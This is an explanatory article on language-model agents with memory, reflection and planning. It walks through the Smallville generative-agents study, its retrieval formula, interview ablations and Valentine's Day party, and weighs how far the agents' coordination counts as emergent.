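# Coordination and social behaviour among language-model agents with memory and planning

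## What these agents are and how to judge their coordination

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly receives a description of its situation and chooses the next action. The action may be a line of dialogue, a move to another room of a simulated house, or a command to another program. Since 2023 researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated towns, video games and social networks, and reported that the agents make acquaintances, spread news, divide up work and hold parties.

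Simulated populations are much older than language models. For decades, social scientists have built agent-based models in which each agent follows a few hand-written rules and exchanges abstract signals, and have studied the patterns that emerge across the whole population. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that agents now talk in ordinary language and start with broad background knowledge of the world. This makes the simulations richer and easier to read, but also harder to interpret, since a model trained on many descriptions of parties may already contain most of what it takes to act one out.

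A small example shows what is involved. An agent plays a townswoman, Ruth. On Monday a neighbour, Paul, invites her to supper on Friday at seven. Ruth has to remember the invitation, decide to go, and turn up on time. ("Remember" and "decide" are shorthand here for things the program does, and they imply nothing about an inner life.)

### Why a bare model forgets

A language model works like a mathematical function, which van Duijn and colleagues write as f(p) → a. The model f takes a prompt p, meaning all the text that goes in, and returns an answer a. This doesn't change the model, so the next call starts from the same state. Chatbots can follow a conversation only because the software around the model pastes the earlier exchanges into each new prompt. The textbook calls this software the harness and defines an agent as the model plus the harness.

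The prompt has a maximum size, the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Suppose Ruth's harness pastes in only the past day's events. By Friday, Paul's invitation from Monday is no longer in the prompt, so the model has no information about it.

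### What memory, reflection and planning add

The usual remedy is an external memory, a record of the agent's experience that the harness keeps outside the model. Retrieval is the selection of the stored memories that the harness puts into the prompt at a given moment. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's choice as a function, in simplified notation a = π(o, m, Q), where a is the action, o is the current observation, m is the retrieved memory, Q is the task, and π is the model's way of turning these inputs into an action.

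They also divide the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. In Ruth's case, formation means that the harness writes down "Paul invited me to supper, Friday at seven". Evolution covers later changes to that record, such as updating the time when Paul moves supper to eight. Retrieval means putting the right line into the prompt on Friday afternoon. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the change of hour is a difficult case. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, observe that information can remain highly relevant in meaning after it has become false. A search by meaning may therefore return the old time, seven, as readily as the new time, eight.

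Reflection is a step in which the model draws general conclusions from its memories and stores them as new memories. From memories of a borrowed ladder and two friendly chats, it might conclude "Paul is becoming a friend", which could affect whether Ruth accepts. The conclusion may be wrong, but it is still stored alongside the real observations. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that when memory grows without restriction, errors spread through it and the agent performs worse.

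To turn up on time, an agent relies on a planning module, a step in which the model writes a schedule or list of intended actions that later steps consult. Without one, if the model is told that it is 6:40 on Friday and a woman is reading on her sofa, the most plausible continuation is that she keeps reading, even if she is due somewhere else. An agent with a written plan may still fail to act on it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", found in tests from 2024 and 2025, in which models produced a correct procedure for a task and then failed to follow it.

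### How agent memory is built in 2025 and 2026

This combination of stored memories, reflection and planning became widely known through Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues presented in 2023 and that is best read as a starting point. Luo and colleagues sort memory designs into storage, which preserves what happened; reflection, which evaluates and corrects it; and experience, which extracts general rules from many similar episodes. They list Smallville's retrieval method, which weighs memories by age and importance, under storage. An experience design might let Ruth infer from ten suppers that guests in this town arrive a quarter of an hour late.

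Context windows have since grown much larger. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the full window holds about 2,500 pages. The specification page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens. Ruth's whole week would fit in either window. But recall gets worse as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot". Long prompts are also expensive. At OpenAI's listed prices, a prompt of a million tokens costs about $20, or about $2 if all of it is already in the company's cache. A town of 25 agents that each act 200 times in a simulated day makes 5,000 calls, so full-length prompts would cost between $10,000 and $100,000 a day, depending on how much is cached.

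Developers therefore still choose what goes into the context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, explains three current techniques. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary, which loses detail by design. The summary might keep the fact that Ruth has plans with Paul but drop the hour. Tool-result clearing deletes bulky material that the agent could fetch again, such as the text of a file, but keeps a record that the agent fetched it. In the third technique, which the guide calls memory, the agent writes notes to storage outside the window and reads them in a later session.

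The model itself chooses what to record in notes of this kind, whereas a simpler harness logs everything. But when a developer switches on Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the company's software automatically adds instructions to the prompt to view the memory directory "BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE" and to record progress on the assumption that the model may be interrupted at any moment. When such agents consult their notes conscientiously, they are partly following these instructions.

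The newest element is the shared memory store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents use at once, with different read and write permissions, and a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. Luo and colleagues suggest that a shared memory of goals can turn isolated behaviour into coordinated execution, and Hu and colleagues list shared memory among the field's open frontiers. Shared memory also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If Paul's agent writes the invitation into a common file and Ruth's agent reads it there, the news has spread without either agent telling the other.

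### Four kinds of social behaviour

Reports about groups of agents often run together four things that call for different evidence.

Knowing of another agent is the least demanding form of social behaviour. Ruth can correctly say who Paul is from one retrieved record or from a line in her starting description. Her answer therefore counts as a new acquaintance only if the information came from a meeting during the simulation.

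A relationship in the fuller sense changes later behaviour. For example, Ruth accepts an invitation from Paul that she would have turned down from a stranger. To establish this, an experimenter needs to erase the history between the two, repeat the invitation, and see whether Ruth's answer changes. Warm words in a transcript are weak evidence of a relationship, because language models produce them for strangers too.

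Suppose Ruth mentions the supper to Clara, and Clara can later say when it is. To show that Ruth passed on the information, the experimenter has to trace Clara's knowledge back to the conversation and rule out a guess or a shared file. The experimenter doesn't have to show that Clara intends to go.

A joint activity is something that several agents do together with an agreed time, place or division of tasks. It depends on coordination, in which agents fit their actions to one another so that together they produce a result none could produce alone. For example, Paul cooks for three, and Ruth and Clara arrive at seven, because of what they have told one another. Counting the agents at the table isn't enough to show that they coordinated, because the count would be the same if their daily routines all put them in Paul's kitchen on Friday evenings.

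These four also need not develop in order, since agents can coordinate without being acquainted. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), agents play a guessing game in which each proposes a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, see one another's guesses or know the size of their group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 53 and ten agents all guess 6. The total of 60 is too high, so they all drop to 5. The total of 50 is then too low, so they all go back to 6. They will never reach 53 if they keep reacting identically, but they can reach it if, say, seven settle on 5 and three on 6.

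### Emergent, scripted and seeded behaviour

Group behaviour is emergent if it arises from the agents' interaction and nobody wrote it into any of them. It is scripted if the prompt or the environment largely dictates it. A run is one complete execution of a simulation from its starting state. A seed is a goal, trait, relationship or fact that the experimenters write into an agent before a run.

Behaviour that follows from a seed can still be unscripted. If the experimenters give Paul the wish to host a supper, the wish is a seed, but the guest list may be emergent. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the best-known party in this literature similarly, saying that a user's prompt started the plan and the agents then spread the invitations. They treat the contrast between assigned roles and emergent behaviour as a matter of degree, since even open-ended simulations involve design choices that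 seed the outcome.

Judging coordination is hard in practice because different causes can leave the same trace. Suppose the record shows three agents at Paul's table at seven. Paul may have told Ruth and Ruth told Clara, which is interaction. Every agent's prompt may contain a sentence about being sociable and accepting invitations; researchers have since audited published simulations for such instructions. The environment may have brought the agents together, through a calendar tool that notifies everyone and moves them to the right house on the hour. Or the model may have reproduced a pattern from its training data, in which neighbours ask each other to supper, guests say yes, and seven is a normal time to eat.

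The training data are the hardest of these to rule out, because experimenters cannot remove them from a finished model. Van Duijn and colleagues write of a "thin line between emergence and retrieval". When agents converge on a norm, it is unclear whether they arrived at it together or each drew it from the same training. Studying arbitrary outcomes partly avoids this problem. The textbook discusses naming games, in which agents meet in pairs and have to agree on what to call something, and a shared convention can form across the whole group. Training does less to produce agreement on a name than on supper, though it can still bias all copies of a model towards the same name.

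Instructions are easier to test, since the experimenter can rewrite them, and Riedl did so. In the main experiments, with groups of ten, some groups received only the rules of the game. In others each agent also received a persona, with an occupation, personality traits and values. A last set received personas plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do. To see whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, Riedl used several statistics, one of which is

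S = I(V; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; V′)

V is the group's error in one round, V′ is its error in the next, and Xₖ is the amount by which agent k's guess departs from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that V gives more information about V′ than the sum of what each Xₖ gives on its own. The measure can miss real synergy, because agents that duplicate one another can push it below zero. As a check, Riedl recalculated the statistics on shuffled data, with the agents' identities scrambled or their guesses shifted in time against one another.

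All three kinds of group showed some emergence in this statistical sense. With only the bare rules, there was little alignment between the agents. Personas produced stable differences between them, but only the added instruction produced differences that complemented one another and served the goal. The division of guesses was emergent, since nobody told any agent which number to settle on, but the agents' disposition to complement one another came from a sentence in the prompt. Many of the more colourful cases are mixed in this way, and calling them simply "emergent" or "scripted" would leave out part of the explanation.

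### Three questions for every case

Judging coordination involves asking what the experimenters supplied in advance. This includes seeds, instructions, the environment's tools, the contents of any shared store, and any text that a vendor's software inserts on its own. For Ruth, it would matter whether her description already listed Paul as a friend.

Evidence of coordination is stronger when the behaviour persists across repeated runs and changed conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a small variation in one agent can change the course of an entire open-ended simulation, so a supper that takes place in one run may fail in the next nine. Besides repeating runs, experimenters can replace the underlying model, reword the prompt, change the partners or alter the surroundings. They can also build a mixed population, whose agents run on different underlying models. This is a demanding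 test because identical copies of a model may coordinate simply by responding alike.

An agent with memory, reflection and planning may behave impressively without needing all three. The standard way to find out which components matter is ablation, which means removing one component and seeing what changes. If, over many runs, Ruth misses supper without the planning module and attends with it, then planning matters for punctuality, though it may not affect whether she remembers Paul.

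Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, show how much such a comparison can reveal even when agents work alone. They gave agents 40 shopping tasks, each made of six steps in which later choices may depend on earlier ones. They tested agents with no memory or with one of three commercial and open memory systems, on three different models, and ran every combination three times. Without memory, agents completed on average 23.8% of the steps. Mem0 and Hindsight raised this to 31.6% and 31.1%, respectively. The gain from the third system, Acontext, was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Hardly any agent completed all six steps of a task, with or without memory.

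The benefit also varied by model. It was largest with GPT-5.5, and there was no reliable gain with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Acontext retrieved the most records, but its agents' answers overlapped least with what it had retrieved. So we can't conclude from a log with the invitation in Ruth's Friday prompt that the invitation affected what she did. Waseem and colleagues caution that each memory system differs from the others in several respects at once, so their results apply to whole combinations of model and memory system and do not identify which mechanism inside Mem0 or Hindsight produced the gain.

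## How the Smallville agents remember, reflect and plan

The Smallville agents choose which memories to retrieve with a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. Most retrieval-based memory systems still use it, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent memory, and almost all later designs refine or replace one part of it. Its faults therefore matter for many systems besides Smallville.

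*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville as a sandbox game like The Sims, with houses, a college dormitory, a park, shops, a café and a bar. All 25 agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Simulating two days in the town took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. The researchers wanted the agents to be believable, and they compare them to animated Disney characters, which seem to act of their own accord without really doing so.

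### What goes into the memory stream

For each agent, the harness keeps a list of records that Park and colleagues call the memory stream. Each record contains a sentence in plain English and the times when the record was created and last retrieved.

Each agent's memory stream already contains memories when the simulation begins. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent, and the harness splits it at the semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory. The pharmacist John Lin starts with memories of his wife Mei, his son Eddy, a colleague with whom he likes to discuss local politics, and an elderly neighbour he considers kind. He also knows of two neighbours he has never met. The researchers therefore created much of the town's social life before the simulation began.

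After that, the stream fills up with observations. At each step, the game server sends the harness the agents and objects within a set visual range, and the harness records them. For Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, the stream might include observations that she is setting out pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty. The harness adds Isabella's conclusions and plans to the same stream, so a single search covers them along with her observations.

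In 2023 an agent's full list of memories didn't fit into the model's context window, and the researchers thought it could distract the model anyway. Summarising the list worked badly. When they asked the agent Isabella what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences led to a vague answer about collaborations and keeping the café clean. When the prompt contained a few relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

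### How retrieval scores a memory

Each search starts from a query, a sentence that describes the question or situation at hand. The harness then gives every memory three scores.

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the memory was last retrieved. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. When the harness creates a memory, it prompts the model to rate how poignant the event is, with brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

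Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the query. A language model turns each of the two texts into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The relevance score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which equals 1 when they point the same way.

Because the three scores have different ranges, the harness rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1:

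x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is a memory's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of that score among all the memories. The harness then adds up the results:

total = recency′ + importance′ + relevance′

The general formula weights each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The prompt includes as many of the highest-ranked memories as fit.

Suppose Clara asks Ruth what she is doing on Friday evening, and Ruth's stream holds only three memories. Each cell below shows the raw score, then the rescaled score.

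| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth bought groceries | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Paul invited Ruth to supper on Friday at seven | 20 | 0.905 → 0.57 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 2.57 |
| Clara asked Ruth to mind her dog at the weekend | 48 | 0.786 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 1.05 |

The invitation comes first by a wide margin, but that margin depends heavily on the model's rating of its importance. If the model had rated the invitation 2, as a routine chat between neighbours, its total would fall to 1.57. Clara's request would then be the most important of the three memories, and its total would rise to 1.55. A slight change in the wording of the question could then put Clara's request ahead of the invitation. The model also rates each memory only once, before anyone knows whether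 the event will matter. *MEMOIR* (2026) identifies this fixed rating as a weakness and proposes updating a memory's importance as the agent uses it.

At a factor of 0.995 per hour, a memory takes nearly six days to lose half its recency. But rescaling stretches the differences between memories to fill the whole range, so Clara's two-day-old request gets a zero. Park and colleagues give the factor as 0.99 in another version of the paper, which would only lower the invitation's total from 2.57 to 2.54.

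The harness also measures recency from a memory's last retrieval, so a memory it retrieves often keeps a high recency score however old it is. This can favour outdated memories. If the harness retrieved the old time of Paul's supper an hour ago but last retrieved the correction yesterday, the old time scores higher on recency.

Hong and He (2025), in *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks*, argue that scores of this kind cannot capture the complicated ways a memory may be relevant to a situation. They trained a small neural network to choose memories instead. During training, a language model compared the network's selections with those of a conventional method and graded both. Hong and He report substantially better retrieval, although a language model also graded the memories in their final tests.

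### How reflection draws conclusions

An agent that has only its observations tends to confuse how often something occurs with how much it matters. Park and colleagues asked the agent Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he named Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, whom he met more often than anyone else but only in passing. With reflection, he named Maria, because the system had inferred that Klaus was passionate about research and that she shared this interest.

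The harness starts a reflection when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150. Sixteen events with the top rating would be enough, as would 76 events rated 2. In practice the agents reflected two or three times a day.

The harness prompts the model with the agent's 100 most recent records to generate the three most salient questions that those records could answer. For Klaus, the questions included what he was passionate about and what his relationship with Maria was. Each question then serves as a query for the retrieval formula, so the search can reach memories much older than the latest hundred. The model is given the retrieved records as a numbered list and generates five conclusions, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One conclusion was that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification, with four records cited as evidence.

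The harness stores each conclusion as a new memory with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, which produces a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements above them. A researcher can use the pointers to trace any odd belief back to its source. They do less to protect the agent from error, because the procedure has no step that checks whether the cited records support the conclusion.

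Reflection clearly helped agents answer questions that required combining several experiences. Without it, Maria said that she did not know what Wolfgang would like for his birthday, although they had talked many times. With it, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition. This is the most promising part of the design for coordination, because an agent that can work out what someone else wants can adjust its own actions to suit them. However, Maria was only answering an interview question, which does not show that she would act on her answer.

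The full system also produced some strange self-descriptions. When the interviewer asked what inspired him most, Klaus mentioned his research and creative writing, but also local politics, medication development, mathematical patterns in nature and a neighbour's art project. Most of these seem to be other people's interests. It is unclear from the answer alone whether they came from a faulty reflection or whether the system retrieved too many conversations.

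### From a day's outline to the next five minutes

Without a plan, the model sends Klaus to lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. When the model follows a plan, he eats lunch at 12:00, works in the library at 1:00 and walks in the park at 3:00.

The harness builds the plan from the top down. Each morning it gives the model a short description of the agent and a summary of the previous day, and asks for a rough plan of the day in five to eight parts. Eddy Lin, who studies music, might get up at 8:00, go to classes at 10:00, work on a composition from 1:00 to 5:00, have dinner at 5:30 and go to bed by 11:00. The model then divides these parts into hour-long blocks, and those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's work on the composition now includes a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The harness fills in these details only for the near future, which saves work because the rest of the day may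 change.

Every entry in an agent's plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. To choose the place, the harness gives the model a list of the areas the agent knows and asks which one suits the activity. It then does the same for the rooms and objects within that area, and ordinary path-finding software walks the character there. Each agent has its own map, which can go out of date while the agent is elsewhere.

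These prompts begin with a short description of the agent. To write it, the harness searches the memory stream for the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress in life, has the model summarise the results, and adds the agent's name, age and traits. The harness refreshes the description at intervals, so an agent's character can drift as new memories displace the original seed memories.

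Agents can miss appointments under this arrangement because none of those three searches is for things the agent has promised to do, and the planning procedure includes no calendar. Ruth's supper on Friday can enter that morning's plan if it appears in one of the summaries, or later in the day if something prompts her to change the plan. Otherwise she may spend the evening at home despite having a record of the invitation. Several Smallville agents told interviewers that they were interested in Isabella's party, although they had made no plan to go.

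### Reacting to others and talking to them

Agents must sometimes depart from their plans to interact with one another. At every time step, the harness gives the model what the agent has just perceived and prompts it to decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with John Lin, who comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The harness searches John's memories twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. It summarises in a few lines that Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition, and likes to walk while thinking about music. It then prompts the model to decide whether John should react and how. The model's output is a suggestion that John ask Eddy about the composition, so the harness rewrites John's plan from that moment on and starts a conversation.

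The model writes John's first line from the same summary and his intention to ask about the music. The harness then separately searches Eddy's memories for what he knows about his father and anything related to John's question. The model writes Eddy's reply from those memories and the dialogue so far. The two agents alternate in this way until one ends the conversation.

One model writes both sides of a conversation, but each call receives only one agent's memories. News can therefore spread through conversation without being copied between memory streams, as it might be in newer systems with shared stores. This takes many steps, and any of them can fail. For Clara to come to supper at Paul's invitation, Ruth's harness has to retrieve the invitation while she is talking to Clara, the model has to mention it, Clara's harness has to retrieve it again later, and her plan has to include it.

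### Retrieval failures and embellished memories

Some of these steps failed in the interviews. The painter Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but when Park and colleagues asked him about the election, he said he hadn't been following it closely. The information was in his memory stream, but retrieval did not return it.

Tom Moreno said that he was not sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party if there was one. The harness had retrieved his plan to talk to her there but not his memory of hearing about the party. The formula scores each memory separately, so it can return one memory without another that is needed to make sense of it. This matters a great deal for joint activities, which usually depend on several connected facts, such as who is attending, where and when.

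More memories also made it harder for the agents to choose a place. At first many had lunch at the café. After some learned about a nearby bar, they started having lunch there instead, although the researchers had meant it as a place to meet later in the day.

Agents also made up details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Here the model filled a gap in the agent's memory with knowledge from its training data. A plausible invention about a neighbour without a famous name would be much harder to notice.

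According to the researchers, agents rarely invented whole experiences and more often said they did not remember. But even small embellishments can spread. If Isabella tells Tom about the announcement, Tom's memory stream will accurately record that he heard it, and he can then repeat it as fact. Park and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately use a carefully worded conversation to convince an agent that a past event took place when it did not.

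### What the interview test measured

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of a two-day simulation. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, they asked who was running for mayor and what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning.

The full system and three reduced versions answered the questions. One reduced version had no access to reflections, and another had no access to reflections or plans. The third had no access to the memory stream, which made it similar to earlier language-model simulations. For comparison, the team hired one crowdworker, a person paid online for small tasks, for each agent. Each worker watched a replay of their agent's life, looked through its memories and wrote answers in its voice.

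A hundred other people served as judges. Each watched the replay of one agent, saw one question from each category with all five answers, and ranked the answers by how believable they were. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
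| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Statistical tests found a significant difference between every pair except the crowdworkers and the version without memory. Park and colleagues put the gap between the top and bottom of the table at eight standard deviations. These standard deviations measure the uncertainty in each rating, not how much individual answers varied, so the figure shows that the order is secure. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, the full system's 8.68-point lead over the bottom of the table means it would win about 93 comparisons in 100, while its 3.01-point lead over the version without reflection means it would win about 69.

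Planning's contribution is harder to judge from the table. The researchers removed plans only from a version that already lacked reflection. This lowered the score by just 1.24 points, but it doesn't show how much planning adds to the complete system. For the questions about plans, they asked agents what they would be doing at a certain hour. An agent can answer well by retrieving its schedule, whether or not it would follow it.

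Park and colleagues conclude that observation, planning and reflection each contribute "critically to the believability" of the agents' behaviour. The ratings of interview answers largely support this, but believability is a weak measure of how closely the agents behave like people. Answers written by people came second to last, below even two of the reduced programs. The crowdworkers who wrote them were not experts, but the ratings probably still reward something besides likeness to people. A likely explanation, given in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), is that text-based evaluations treat fluency, consistent style and coherence over short stretches as signs of realism.

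A review of 35 simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that 15 were validated only by subjective checks, such as human ratings or a loose resemblance to known social patterns. Most of the 35 also relied on a single run.

The more serious problem for anyone interested in coordination is that the reduced versions relied on memories produced by the full system. The researchers ran the town with the full system and restricted access to the memory stream only for the interviews. Suppose the complete Ruth goes to Paul's supper because she had planned to. On Saturday an interviewer questions a version of Ruth that cannot see her plans. This version can still describe the meal in detail because the complete Ruth was there. If she had lived through the week without planning, she might have missed the supper and had nothing to describe.

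Park and colleagues were aware of this and argue that it makes their figures conservative, since agents with reduced systems would have followed a different path through the two days. They also had a good reason for the choice, because separate simulations would have drifted apart and the judges could no longer have compared answers about the same life. The design suits a test of how well an agent can talk about its experience, but it cannot show which component makes a group turn up in the same place at the same time, because no group ever acted with a component removed.

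Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, ran the kind of test missing here, but on a different system. They simulated a dinner party in ancient Pompeii with ten agents, all running on GPT-5.4, and gave them a memory store modelled on Smallville's. They argue that coordination in such simulations depends on individual plans happening to coincide, and can easily fail when someone doesn't appear. Their own agents begin an activity only when its social conditions are met. A guest waits for the host to lead the way to the dining room, and if the dancer is missing, the host can send a servant to fetch her.

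Liu and colleagues reran the evening from the beginning with parts of this machinery removed. Agents that could not prompt others, issue requests or work a request into their own plans never completed the sequence of events. Two other reduced versions finished, but 37 judges who did not know which version they were watching rated both below the full system on group synchronisation. These comparisons rest on only two runs of each reduced version, and in one of them the researchers had to give the guests the host's timetable to keep the party moving. The removed parts were also coordination rules that the researchers had written themselves. Memory, which both the Pompeian and Smallville agents have, stayed on throughout.

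## The Valentine's Day party in Smallville

The simulation covered 13 and 14 February 2023. Before it began, Park and colleagues gave Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m. on the 14th. They also made Sam Moore a candidate for mayor. No other agent started with information about the party or the candidacy, and the researchers did nothing to spread it during the two days.

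On the 13th Isabella invited friends and customers whenever she met them, and spent the afternoon decorating. Maria Lopez, a regular customer and close friend, came in and agreed to help when Isabella asked. Maria's description included a crush on Klaus Mueller, the sociology student. That night Maria invited him to join her at the party, and he accepted. At five o'clock on Valentine's Day, five agents arrived at the café, including Maria and Klaus.

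News of Sam's candidacy also spread through conversation. Sam told Tom Moreno about it in the grocery store. Later that day Tom discussed Sam's chances with John Lin, who had already heard about it from someone else.

### How far the news travelled

At the end of the second day, the researchers asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the Valentine's Day party and who was running for mayor. They marked each answer as a yes or a no. For every yes, they searched the agent's memory stream and found the conversation in which it had learned the news.

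| | Agents who knew at the start | Agents who knew at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Isabella's party | 1 (4%) | 13 (52%) |
| Sam's candidacy | 1 (4%) | 8 (32%) |

This is the most solid result of the run because the researchers searched for the source conversation. The search rules out lucky guesses and guards against software faults. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes "contextual eavesdropping", in which the simulation framework accidentally leaks private information to an agent. If the researchers had relied on the interviews alone, they would have counted any such leak as news passed by word of mouth.

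It is less clear why the party became better known than the candidacy. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reused the town to study how agents react to news of an epidemic, and it includes a table of who knows whom on the first morning. Isabella starts with nine acquaintances and Sam with ten, so she did not have the larger circle, at least in that version of the town. But she meets many of the others while working at the café counter, and a host has an obvious reason to mention her party. The difference could also be chance, since there was only one run.

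### What counted as a relationship

To measure new relationships, Park and colleagues asked each agent whether it knew of each of the other 24, once at the start and once at the end. They counted a tie between two agents if each knew of the other. They then calculated the network density, the share of all possible ties that exist:

η = 2|E| / (|V| (|V| − 1))

Here |V| is the number of agents and |E| is the number of ties. The density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible ties among 25 agents. The researchers again compared the answers with the memory streams and found that 6 of 453 were hallucinated.

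Some of these ties came from real encounters. Sam did not know the photographer Latoya Williams at the start. They introduced themselves in the park, where she told him she was taking pictures for a project. At a later meeting, he remembered the project and asked her how it was going.

The density figure counts a tie whenever two agents know of each other, so it cannot show how many of the other ties were like this one. The interview question would not distinguish John Lin's friends from the two neighbours he has never met. Agents can also learn a name by observing someone nearby, without either of them speaking. In a small town, two days of walking past one another could produce many such ties.

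The starting figure is uncertain too. Choi and colleagues' table contains 94 pairs who know each other, almost twice as many as the original density implies. They may have used fuller biographies, or the first round of interviews in the original study may have missed acquaintances that were already in the agents' memories. If the interviews missed some, the true increase was smaller than reported.

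### Where the guests dropped out

Isabella had 24 potential guests. Park and colleagues interviewed those who had heard about the party but stayed away, so we can tell roughly at what stage each one dropped out.

| What happened | Agents |
|---|---|
| Never heard about the party | 12 |
| Heard, and later cited a conflict | 3 |
| Heard and expressed interest, but made no plan to go | 4 |
| Heard and came | 5 |

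Half of the town never heard about the party. Of the 12 agents who did, seven never made a plan to attend. The researchers don't describe any agent who planned to go but turned up at the wrong place or time. The difficult step was getting the invitation from the memory stream into the day's plan, as the design of the planning module would suggest.

The line between the three agents with conflicts and the four without plans is blurred, because it depends on what the agents said in interviews. The painter Rajiv Patel counts as having a conflict. He said he was focusing on his upcoming show and added, "I don't really have time to make any plans for Valentine's Day." Being busy with a show is a reason to stay at home, but it isn't a specific commitment at five o'clock. The model also wrote this explanation in response to a question, so it does not show that Rajiv had considered the invitation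 on the day and turned it down.

A single run cannot show whether five guests is typical. In three later reruns with a newer model and no epidemic, Choi and colleagues counted eight, six and eight guests.

### What the researchers supplied

According to the abstract of the original paper, the party grew from "a single user-specified notion", Isabella's wish to hold it. The main text adds Maria's crush on Klaus, and a full list of what the user specified would be longer still.

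The most important seed was the party's time and place. Agreeing on these is often the hardest part of arranging a gathering, and no agent in Smallville had to do it. Isabella already had a date, start and end times, and a café, so the guests only had to accept.

The researchers may also have supplied Isabella's wish to spread the news. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which presents a cheaper version of the system, describes her as planning to host the party and "invite as many people as possible". If her starting description contained something similar, the invitations were part of her instructions, and the model chose only whom to invite and what to say. This matters because the workshop study that described the eavesdropping fault also found that agents were "robust to (mis)information spread without deliberate encouragement", meaning that they did not readily pass things on unless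 prompted.

The agents' written biographies, which included existing relationships, gave Isabella friends to invite and a job that brought customers to her. They also gave Maria a reason to invite Klaus, who is not among Isabella's acquaintances in Choi and colleagues' table. Some agents were sociable from the start. Eddy Lin's listed traits, for example, are "friendly, outgoing, hospitable".

Hobbs Cafe was an easy place for the agents to meet. Every agent began with a map of its home, its workplace and the shops it often visited. Eddy's map included the café, and Klaus usually had lunch there. Smallville's stores closed at around five, when the party was due to start, so shopkeepers were likely to be free. The language model had also been trained on many stories about Valentine's Day, so it was likely to have a young woman with a secret crush invite the man she liked to a party.

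### The case for emergence

Park and colleagues argue that the behaviour was still emergent. They set Isabella's intention and Maria's crush, and the system produced the rest, including the invitations, decorating, date and arrivals. They point out that a developer who wanted such a party in a conventional video game would have to script the behaviour of tens of characters by hand.

Joon Sung Park, the paper's lead author, made the same case in *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "We didn't design anything at a societal level." He compared the result to a domino effect, in which believable individuals should form a group that behaves like people. The group's behaviour surprised him less than the individual agents working at all.

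The evidence supports much of the claim that the agents' coordination was emergent. Nobody wrote a guest list or decided who would tell whom, and the researchers found the conversation in which each of the 12 agents heard about the party. Seven of the 12 did not attend, which also suggests emergence, since a scripted party would be unlikely to have so many absences.

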